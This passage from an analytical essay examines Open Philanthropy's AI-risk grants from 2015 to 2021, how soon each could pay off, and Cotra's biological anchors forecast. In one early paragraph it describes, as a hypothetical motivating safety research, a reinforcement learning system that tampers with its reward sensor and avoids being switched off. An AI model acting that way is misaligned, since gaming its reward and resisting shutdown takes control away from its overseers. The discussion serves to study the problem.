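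A funder who works on that schedule and wants results by 2036 has to start in 2016. The urgency is about when to start, so the funder can still choose slow projects. But work at the slow end of Karnofsky's range would come too late for the early scenario, and he did not say in either post which end the AI grants should aim for.

### Would early research be wasted?

Karnofsky had long doubted that anyone could do useful technical work so far ahead. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI would change so much before becoming transformative that research on 2016 systems would be irrelevant. This is close to what Toby Ord called nearsightedness. By May 2016, Karnofsky had two answers to this argument.

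The 10% chance mattered because AI would have less time to change if transformative AI came within twenty years, so research on current methods would be more likely to apply to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety technique from 2016 has a 50% chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within twenty years and a 5% chance if it arrives later. Early arrival then contributes 0.10 × 50% = 5 percentage points to the technique's overall chance of being relevant, and later arrival contributes 0.90 × 5% = 4.5. More than half of the total comes from early arrival, even though it is unlikely. A funder who dismissed early arrival would put the overall chance at 5%, while Karnofsky would put it at 9.5%.

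His other answer was that, after more conversations about open technical problems, he thought a substantial amount of work was worth doing "regardless of how long" transformative AI took. His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A system that plays Atari games can only raise its reward by scoring points, but a more capable one acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being switched off. That would correctly solve the problem as its designers wrote it down, and it might not show up in tests on a weaker system. Other problems included learning people's values from their behaviour and noticing when a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on.

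Karnofsky thought work on such problems might produce solutions, or steps towards them, and might clarify what people should want from AI systems already in use. It would also help to build a community of researchers, which is hard without concrete problems to work on. That community would still be a benefit even if every technique became obsolete. So the 10% chance strengthened the case for technical research, but Karnofsky had enough other reasons that he might well have funded it anyway.

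### What favoured patience

Karnofsky thought transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years" away. Work on such a distant technology could easily be futile, so he planned to do what he thought philanthropy did best and give fields and institutions steady support as they grew. He called this work "necessarily slow", and it meant choosing groups largely for their leaders and mission, without asking for immediate results. He already favoured this approach in areas such as immigration policy, although nobody was forecasting a transformation there by 2036.

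Karnofsky's interest in slow projects also came from reading about past philanthropy. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once been pessimistic about any project without quick feedback on whether it was working, and that this reading had moderated his view. He told 80,000 Hours that donors had helped to create whole academic fields, such as geriatrics, by paying for professors, students and conferences together. He said he wanted something similar for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

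Karnofsky also saw few grants that Open Philanthropy could make quickly. Normally he would have counted that against a cause, because staff were short of time and finding grants in a small field would take a lot of it. He made an exception for AI and hoped that a year of attention from senior staff would lead to better opportunities later.

He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that relied on a precise prediction. This is sensible when forecasts are poor, but it can mean that no project is designed for an unlikely scenario. Suppose one project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none otherwise, while another does 3 units if it comes early and 1 if it comes late. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the specialised project has an expected value of 1 and the general one has a higher expected value, 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, even though it does less than a third as much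 good if AI comes early. A funder who sincerely believed in the 10% chance could therefore choose the general project every time and never fund one designed for early AI.

Fear of doing harm pushed in the same direction. Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated press coverage, then to premature regulation, and then to hostility from AI researchers who opposed it. He later told 80,000 Hours that hype had stunted the growth of nanotechnology as an academic field, and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. The worry was reasonable for someone trying to win over academics. But public pressure and regulation are among the few things that might have an effect within a couple of years, so his caution ruled out some of the fastest responses if transformative AI came early. He thought regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful because the AI systems of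 2016 posed few risks, but this leaves open how long a government would need to prepare if transformative AI were fifteen years away.

### The four kinds of grant

Karnofsky planned to look for four kinds of grant: quick grants to groups already working on AI risk, technical research on preventing accidents, analysis of strategy and policy, and programmes to train new people. He also planned to consider anything else promising that came up.

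The case for quick, "shovel-ready" grants had little to do with forecasts. They needed little investigation, so they would have appealed to a busy funder even if AI were a century away. The possibility that AI will arrive early is another reason to favor them, because an existing group can start at once, though its work may still take decades.

Technical research is most clearly linked to the 10% forecast through Karnofsky's answer to the objection that such research would be obsolete. The ways he proposed to fund it included academic centres, open competitions, workshops and support for individual researchers. These were less obviously suited to an early deadline. A workshop can influence someone's research within months, but a new centre has to recruit staff and students before it produces much. The forecast gave him a reason to fund the research, but it didn't determine which of these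 methods to choose.

For strategy and policy, he wanted institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond in different scenarios, and to identify signs that one of them was becoming more likely. Such plans would be especially useful if transformative AI arrived early, because a surprise leaves the least time to think, but they would be useful whenever it arrived. He expected that some of the analysis might simply argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, which someone mainly concerned about an early arrival would be unlikely to commission.

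Training programmes, such as fellowships, seem to most reflect the expectation that transformative AI was probably more than twenty years away. Karnofsky argued that having more people with technical backgrounds thinking about AI risk could be valuable later, even if none of the work he supported in the meantime proved useful. This argument is stronger the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, but it can still apply if it arrives by 2036, since fellows who started in 2016 would finish their training long before then.

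### Did the 10% decide what to fund?

Someone who expected transformative AI in 2060 and gave no special weight to earlier dates could have written nearly the same list. Karnofsky did not divide the budget between early and later scenarios, or say what he wanted to have ready by a given year. He told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he was happy if more people were doing AI safety research than before, a measure of progress that would have suited either forecast. The posts therefore suggest that the 10% estimate had more influence on how high AI ranked than on what to fund. Karnofsky still called AI "a very long-time-horizon cause" in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, after a year in which Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants.

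The best evidence against that view comes from Dewey (2017), who was in charge of the grants. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, he restated the forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036, so that the deadline would not slip as people kept quoting it. He said that Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if AI came that soon, so a major criterion for its work was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about twenty years. Dewey was saying, years before the complaints about timelines, that the early scenario affected the choice of work.

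Open Philanthropy had already used a test of this kind on MIRI, the organisation Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed MIRI's main research programme, which was highly theoretical. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among them that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within twenty years through deep learning. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, partly for this reason and partly because the reviewers were unimpressed by the programme's progress. Yudkowsky later accused Open Philanthropy of not taking the possibility of early transformative AI seriously enough.

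However, the criterion did not favour quick projects over slow ones in general. Dewey described his whole strategy as field building. He wanted transformative AI to arrive in a world where experts had been criticising each other's work for years, rather than one where it came as a surprise and few people had spent their careers on its dangers. He thought field building would help even if time was short. Doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills, so getting them to work on safety was among the best ways to have experts ready soon. He was much less sure about strategy and policy, and admitted that Open Philanthropy did not really know how to build that field.

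Whether Dewey was right depends on how the 10% is spread over the twenty years. If it is spread evenly, half of it comes before 2026, when a field founded in 2016 would still be young. But Muehlhauser had confidently ruled out AI that could do most human jobs within ten years. Transformative AI is a somewhat easier standard to meet and might have come sooner, but someone who shared his view would still have put most of the 10% between 2026 and 2036. In that case, a field that took ten years to build would have been ready in time for most of the 10%, and one that took fifteen years would have been ready for about half.

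## 2015 to 2021: What the grants paid for and how soon they could help

By the end of 2021, about 70% of the money in Open Philanthropy's main AI grants had gone to two organisations, the AI laboratory OpenAI and a new think tank in Washington. Dewey's criterion, that a project be useful if artificial general intelligence arrives within about twenty years, is a poor guide to this split because many projects can meet it.

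### The main grants

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Up to 3 years | Part of its open research competition |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of an academic centre |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | General support |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | General support, with a board seat |
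| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Technical research |
| 2017 | Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's Stanford lab | About $2,750,000 | Unclear | Technical research |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| 2018 to 2021 | AI Fellowship, four yearly classes | $6,870,000 | 5 years per class | Support for 29 doctoral students |
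| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of a think tank |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Unclear | General support |
| January 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $8,000,000 | Unclear | General support |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | More research and student training |
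| August 2021 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| 2021 | Redwood Research | $9,420,000 | Unclear | General support |
| 2021 | Percy Liang's Stanford lab | $1,500,000 | 3 years | Research and training |

These grants add up to about $188 million. Nearly all the figures come from the funder's own pages. The figure in the last row comes from a copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. The 2017 figure for Berkeley AI Research and Stanford is calculated by subtracting MIRI's grant from a published total of $6.5 million for all three. The list omits about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2016 because it is hard to tell what kind of work the money paid for.

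Many smaller grants are missing too, but they account for little of the money. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis from 2022, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021 and projected $105 million for 2025. Without the inflation built into it, that projection is about $96 million in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, so its value for 2018 is about $31 million. A line fitted this way equals the average of the data at the middle year, which is 2018, so the total for the seven years is seven times that value, or roughly $216 million. The grants in the table make up nearly nine tenths of that.

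Yearly totals swing widely because a multi-year grant counts in full in the year it was awarded. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put AI grants at about $40 million for 2017, up from about $11 million in 2016. The grants in the table come to only $1.2 million for 2018, then $60 million for 2019, $10 million for 2020 and $71 million for 2021. The think tank's $55 million grant has an award date of January 2019, but Karnofsky (2019) counted it as a 2018 recommendation in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

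One large grant can also make a cause look better funded than it usually is. In 2017, AI received more than criminal justice reform (about $20 million), farm animal welfare (about $20 million) or biosecurity (about $15 million), but three quarters of the AI money was a single grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, AI would have received about $10 million, the least of the four causes.

### How soon each grant could help

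It is harder to establish how soon a grant could have helped than how large it was. A reasonable rule is to ask when what Open Philanthropy mainly wanted from the grant could first have been ready for use.

The grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was meant to build a research field. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Open Philanthropy expected the centre to draw researchers into AI safety and to establish the subject within machine learning. It gave a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The centre could have met that forecast without having produced a useful safety technique. A student who joined in 2017 might finish a doctorate around 2022, so five to ten years seems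 a fair estimate of the delay before the grant could help.

More money might have shortened the delay. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, while the grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give substantial funding soon. The 2021 renewal was about twice as large, and by then the centre could use new money faster. But the renewal paid for student training as well as research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), so it belongs in the same class as the first grant.

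Dewey said in his talk that he made growing the field a goal in itself because a funder can track a field's size and quality over time and see which grants help it grow. Nobody can run several experiments on the long-run future to see which grants improve it. He admitted that growth might be the wrong aim. He also described a chicken-and-egg problem, because a field needs professors, students and workshops all at once, and he thought money could solve it directly in machine learning.

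Ten new doctoral students add as much to the field's measured growth as ten experienced researchers who change subject, or more if the students stay in the field longer. This is a drawback of tracking growth for anyone worried that transformative AI could arrive early, because the experienced researchers can help years sooner. Dewey answered that early-career students would explore more widely and produce much of the best research. That may well be true, but it concerns the quality of their research, and they would still need time to produce it.

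The AI Fellowship followed from this reasoning. It supported 29 doctoral students from 2018 to 2021, and the yearly amounts listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* add up to about $237,000 per student. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and, in 2021, four from 397. A delay of five to ten years seems plausible here too, although a fellow already partway through a doctorate could be ready sooner. The fellowship seems to be the longest-term work Open Philanthropy funded, yet it received less than 4% of the money.

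Grants to established university labs are harder to classify by how soon they could help. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant for technical research, which might give results within two or three years. But Dewey described the grant as a way to involve students arriving that autumn, and Open Philanthropy hoped its 2021 grant to Stanford would speed up technical progress and build a "pipeline" of younger researchers. The main classification below puts the labs at five to ten years. They received $6.65 million in all, so moving them to another category makes a modest difference.

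MIRI is the clearest example of a grantee whose work would be slow to help. Its main research programme dealt with basic questions about how an ideal reasoner would behave, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that it would help within twenty years. Open Philanthropy compared the work the advisers reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. A funder that applied Dewey's criterion strictly might have stopped funding MIRI after the first $500,000.

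Instead, the grants grew. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gave two main reasons for the grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

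Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but thought it had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because nobody else was doing anything like it. Neither reason depended on when AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its total support to $14.6 million, more than twice what the fellowship received. This counts against the idea that the twenty-year criterion controlled the budget. Some of the money may have paid for work that could help sooner, though, because in 2016 MIRI had also started a machine learning programme, which was too new for the advisers to review thoroughly.

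Redwood Research, at the other extreme, was a new non-profit whose staff worked directly on AI alignment. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million in four grants in 2021. Its researchers didn't have to finish a degree or establish an academic field before their work could help, so a delay of under five years seems right. Its next grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2022, was $10.7 million for just 18 months.

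### The think tank decides the result

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analyzes new technologies and national security, especially AI, for policymakers. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy said it wanted policymakers to have good advice "over the long run". CSET's advice could still begin to help early, although that phrase suggests slow results.

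CSET began with people who already knew government, including its first director, Jason Matheny, who had led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Two more grants followed in 2021, one of $8 million in January (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, 2021) and one of $38.92 million in August (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, 2021). CSET put the latest increase at $42 million, slightly more than the funder's figure, and reported that it had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports. If transformative AI had looked close in 2023, the US government could have called on a working team. By that standard, CSET took less than five years to become useful.

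The team might still have had little useful advice for the government. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant could be premature because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood. It also acknowledged that CSET might prompt harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI. Open Philanthropy later wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was hard to find policy goals that would clearly help. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Someone who thinks researchers had to settle such questions before CSET's advice could reduce risk should assume a delay of five to ten years.

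CSET received $102 million of the $188 million, so this judgement outweighs all the others:

| Payoff delay | All main grants | Same, with CSET at 5–10 years | Without CSET and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 59% | 5% | 17% |
| 5 to 10 years | 17% | 71% | 57% |
| Over 10 years | 8% | 8% | 26% |
| OpenAI, unclassified | 16% | 16% | – |

Quick-payoff work made up 59% of Open Philanthropy's funding if grants to the think tank CSET are counted as quick-payoff, and 5% if they are not. Any claim that Open Philanthropy mostly funded such work, or hardly funded any, therefore depends on how CSET is classified.

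The column without CSET and OpenAI is a better guide to technical safety research, although it also includes training. Of the remaining $56 million, only Redwood's $9.4 million clearly went to quick-payoff work, and Redwood received it in 2021, the last year of the period. Counting the university labs as quick-payoff work raises that share from 17% to 29% for the whole period, and from zero to 16% for the years before 2021. These figures are fairly good evidence for the complaint about the mix, at least on the technical side. Someone who took the chance of transformative AI within ten years seriously in 2016 would probably have wanted more people working on the systems that already existed.

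But most of the remaining money went to work that would take five to ten years to help, which is in time for much of the period to 2036. A critic of that work has to show either that transformative AI was likely to arrive in the first half of the period or that Open Philanthropy could have spent the same money better.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year in general support for three years, with Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board and overseeing its safety and governance work with another director. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

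It is hard to say how soon the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could have helped. A director can object to a dangerous decision at the next meeting, so the grant could have reduced risk within months. But the most important decisions may come just before transformative AI, and the grant would affect those only if its influence lasted. The money covered three years, and Open Philanthropy held the seat for only a few. If transformative AI arrived in 2026 or 2036, the grant could help mainly through lasting changes in OpenAI's habits or staff, or through what Open Philanthropy had learned from the partnership.

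Open Philanthropy did give the possibility of early transformative AI as a reason for the grant. It wrote that AI safety would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence in that case than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to whatever happened. This 2017 document is among the best evidence for the funder's defenders, because it shows that the possibility of early transformative AI helped justify three quarters of that year's AI funding.

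An outsider cannot tell how much the decision rested on the forecast and how much on knowing and trusting the people involved. Open Philanthropy listed several other reasons, including OpenAI's importance to AI research in general, and said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking. It also disclosed at the time that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

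It is also unclear what the money changed. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one contributor recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman would have liked Open Philanthropy to join but did not press for the grant. A commenter disputed that the grant had helped create OpenAI, and described Karnofsky's role as encouraging its leaders to spend time on safety and governance. If these accounts are right, the grant bought a few years of access and did little to speed OpenAI up. But they are recollections, and the commenter conceded that a single director's influence is hard to establish.

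If the grant is instead treated as support for OpenAI's safety research, some of it could count as quick-payoff work, but counting all $30 million that way would be too generous. In a 2017 project that Dewey praised, OpenAI and DeepMind had people rate an AI system's behaviour and used the ratings to guide its training. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, so the research was in wide use within about six years. But Open Philanthropy had no direct role in that collaboration, and most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on making AI more capable. People who think OpenAI made AI more dangerous would object to the grant however soon it took effect.

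### Arrival in 2026, 2031 or 2036

A twenty-year forecast includes the possibility that transformative AI could arrive in ten years, so a grant that would help by the twentieth year may still come too late. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2018 has thirteen years for research after finishing if AI arrives in 2036, but only three if it arrives in 2026. A student who starts in 2021 has ten years in the first case and none in the second.

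The same test can be applied roughly to the whole list. Suppose quick-payoff work takes three years to become useful, work in the middle class takes seven and MIRI's research takes fifteen. A grant is in time if its award year plus this delay falls no later than the year AI arrives. CSET counts as quick here, and OpenAI is left out:

| Year AI arrives | Share of money in time | Share in time, without CSET |
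|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80% | 44% |
| 2031 | 91% | 75% |
| 2036 | 100% | 100% |

Every grant passes the test of being useful by 2036, even those to MIRI, with their fifteen-year delay. A funder could therefore apply that test sincerely and still choose almost any mix of grants. To prepare for transformative AI arriving early in the twenty-year period, Dewey would also have needed to test the grants against an earlier date.

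If transformative AI arrived in 2026, more than half of the money outside CSET would come too late. If CSET also needed seven years, the share of all the money on the list that could help in time would fall from 80% to 51%, because only CSET's 2019 grant would be early enough. But a grantmaker who shared Muehlhauser's confidence that AI would not be able to do most human jobs by 2026 had more reason to care about arrival around 2031, and between 75% and 91% of the money could help by then.

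These percentages are probably too favourable. They are calculated as if recipients spent each grant in its first year, but Berkeley's 2021 grant runs for five years, and a student who starts a doctorate in the last of them will finish around 2030. They also include, at full value, work that becomes useful only in the year AI arrives, when developers may have no time to adopt it. Work can also be on time but irrelevant, which was the advisers' main worry about MIRI. If MIRI's work is no help, no matter when AI arrives, the share in time for 2036 falls to 91%, or 74% without CSET.

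### A smaller funder

The Future of Life Institute's smaller 2015 grant competition funded short projects, but they also served the longer-term aim of developing the field.

Russell's funding shows how the two can overlap, because a short research project supported him before he became the head of a long-term institution. He had about $340,000 from the institute, most of it already committed, when Open Philanthropy agreed to give his new centre sixteen times as much. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $100,000 in 2017, mainly to organise a further call for technical proposals.

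The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI grant, including those made after 2021, was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Many of its grants went to individuals who wanted to retrain or do independent research. An independent researcher may produce something useful in months, while someone retraining may need several years, and the fund's overall totals do not separate the two. Small grants would have one advantage if transformative AI arrived early, because the fund could pay a single person to start work without waiting for anyone to build an institution.

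### What hindsight distorts

Some published amounts differ from what grantmakers originally approved. Good Ventures once listed two grants to Redwood totaling $8.79 million, and Open Philanthropy's later page lists four totaling $9.42 million. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy changed the figure for Berkeley's 2021 grant. These changes are too small to affect the broad shares, but because of them the table partly reflects decisions made after 2021.

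The stated purposes call for more caution because recipients usually reviewed the grant pages before publication, and many pages were written by someone other than the person who investigated the grant. Such a page is likely to describe a project's aims politely and leave out some of the private argument for or against it. The grantmakers may have discussed early AI even where a page does not mention it, as with CSET.

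The work that later became possible is also a poor standard for judging the old mix of grants. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) counted $28 million in technical grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and found that 68% of it went to testing and benchmarking AI systems. That is about $19 million in one year, more than Redwood and the university labs together received from the main grants between 2015 and 2021. In 2017 a funder could have paid people to develop testing methods, but they would have had much weaker systems to try them on than the powerful language models available by 2024.

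Open Philanthropy also made its largest commitments before it had studied its own forecast in depth. In April 2019 Karnofsky announced that staff would examine the arguments for and against views that shaped its priorities, such as the view that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036. Open Philanthropy had awarded more than half of the $188 million before that announcement.

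## 2020 to 2022: The biological anchors forecast and the objections to it

Ajeya Cotra began studying AI timelines for Open Philanthropy around May 2019, a month after Karnofsky's announcement. She posted the result on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked for comments but asked readers not to share the main charts widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The report was still a draft in May 2021. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that she had grown sick of working on it, and that some people she respected feared a more polished version would encourage investment in AI.

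Cotra wanted to know when an AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. She imagined a single system that, once copies of it were in use everywhere, would make the economy double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

An AI system learns by trial and error in a process called training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Earlier forecasters had mostly asked when a computer as powerful as a human brain would be cheap. Cotra also counted the computation needed to train a system to make good use of that computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train.

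Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Cotra made six estimates by comparison with biology and called them anchors:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
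| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, and the weights come from *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022). Epoch AI listed slightly different weights, 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Cotra set aside the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

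The evolution estimate multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second per animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm. The lifetime estimate starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it to 10²⁸, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. She still gave it little weight, because AI systems had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task.

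Cotra also lowered the probability of training requirements so low that somebody could already have paid to meet them. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost $1 million to train, someone would almost certainly have trained one already, but she was much less sure of this at tens of billions of dollars. People who expected AI within about five years thought she trusted markets too much. The adjustment mattered to a funder worried about early AI because it reduced the probability only of early dates. Cotra told Filan that if she had trusted markets less and expected more sudden progress, her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

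Cotra's colleague David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes its "ecumenical" approach of taking a weighted average, which keeps some probability on every anchor's dates, however odd the anchor. If Cotra had instead treated the anchors as six measurements of one quantity and pooled them, her curve would have been narrower, with less probability on very early and very late dates.

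### One anchor, worked through to a date

Cotra gave the most weight to the medium-horizon network. Joe Carlsmith, another colleague, had estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The central figure of 10¹⁵ comes from assuming that each synapse, a connection between brain cells, fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. Cotra multiplied this by ten, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the model, to allow for human designs being less efficient than the brain.

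The horizon is roughly how long the model has to run before its performance can be scored. A prediction of the next word can be scored at once, while a game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a result. In Alexander's summary, training a brain-sized model takes about 10³⁰ FLOP at the shortest horizon, and the total rises in proportion to the horizon. If the shortest horizon is one second, the middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours, and training at that horizon takes about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

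Cotra estimated the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed. The price of computation, about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, would halve every 2.5 years. The largest budget for a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

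Her full model uses a wide range for the compute requirement and lets the trends eventually level off. The simplified version below uses single values. It assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, that the price of compute halves equally fast, and that US GDP grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
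|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion | – |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $1,200 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $290 billion | $440 billion |

The cost falls below the budget during 2044. The same calculation gives about 2037 for the short-horizon network and 2054 for the long-horizon one. In Cotra's full model, the two extreme anchors are much further apart. *Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines*, a 2022 forum post, gives median dates of 2032 for the lifetime anchor and 2090 for the evolution anchor.

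A tenfold change in the FLOP needed moves the date in this example by only two and a half to four years, because training becomes affordable so quickly. This is why Cotra could get a usable date from estimates that differ by a factor of ten trillion, but it also means that errors in the trends can throw the date off more than errors in the anchors.

### What the forecast implied for the next twenty years

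According to Alexander, the anchors together put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and just under 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, the figure people usually quote. But a straight line between the 2031 and 2052 figures gives a probability of about 27% by 2040, twenty years after she posted the draft.

The same line gives about 20% for 2036, the deadline in Karnofsky's original forecast. Cotra's spreadsheet showed roughly the same figure when she spoke to Filan. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her overall estimate from 2020 as about 15%.

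Karnofsky's overall forecast in 2021 was more cautious, at more than 10% by 2036 and a median of 2060. It still implies a chance of about 18% for the twenty years to 2041. Both forecasts therefore put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years higher than the "at least 10%" of 2016, partly because the twenty-year window now ended later.

Karnofsky chose the later median to be conservative. In August 2021, he wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he preferred to err in that direction, although Cotra's method seemed more likely to put transformative AI too late than too early. In December, he added in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he and Cotra both tended to push their dates later for "burden of proof" reasons, and that he did so more than she did.

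This caution may be reasonable in a forecast, but it can be harmful in a plan. A commenter under his reply argued that when people decide what to do, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to wait, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. The person who answered, apparently Karnofsky, agreed and said he often acted as though about 10 to 15 years remained, "partly because I think leverage is especially high" if AI comes in that range. This is good evidence for the funder's defenders, since it was written before ChatGPT and distinguishes the median forecast from the date used for planning. But it describes how one person tended to act, and a funder can hold that attitude without making the grants that follow from it.

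Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of per cent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could be more "opinionated" about how to spend it. It might already know which companies would build the technology and roughly how they would train it, so it could support research and advocacy aimed at those companies and methods.

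If she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have cared more about slow, broad projects. Her examples were working with high-school students, trying to influence political parties over many years, and teaching the principles of effective altruism widely. Open Philanthropy would have wanted to reach people whose children might become AI researchers, rather than those who were doctoral students at the time.

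By Cotra's account, the forecast supported the bet Open Philanthropy was already making, so it gave the funder little reason to change course. Yudkowsky later claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that beliefs like these controlled its funding. But even a doctoral fellowship is fairly quick compared with the projects Cotra would have favoured for AI arriving in 2060.

The conclusion that early AI was plausible also held under large changes to the model. When Cotra removed all future progress in algorithms, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from 20% to 12%. When she assumed that spending would double every year instead of every two and a half years, it rose from 20% to 25%. She was less sure how the early probability was spread over the years. If AI developers were already willing to spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion, the chance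 of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. She was most confident in the median, although Open Philanthropy cared more about the early dates.

### Does AI have to use computation as brains do?

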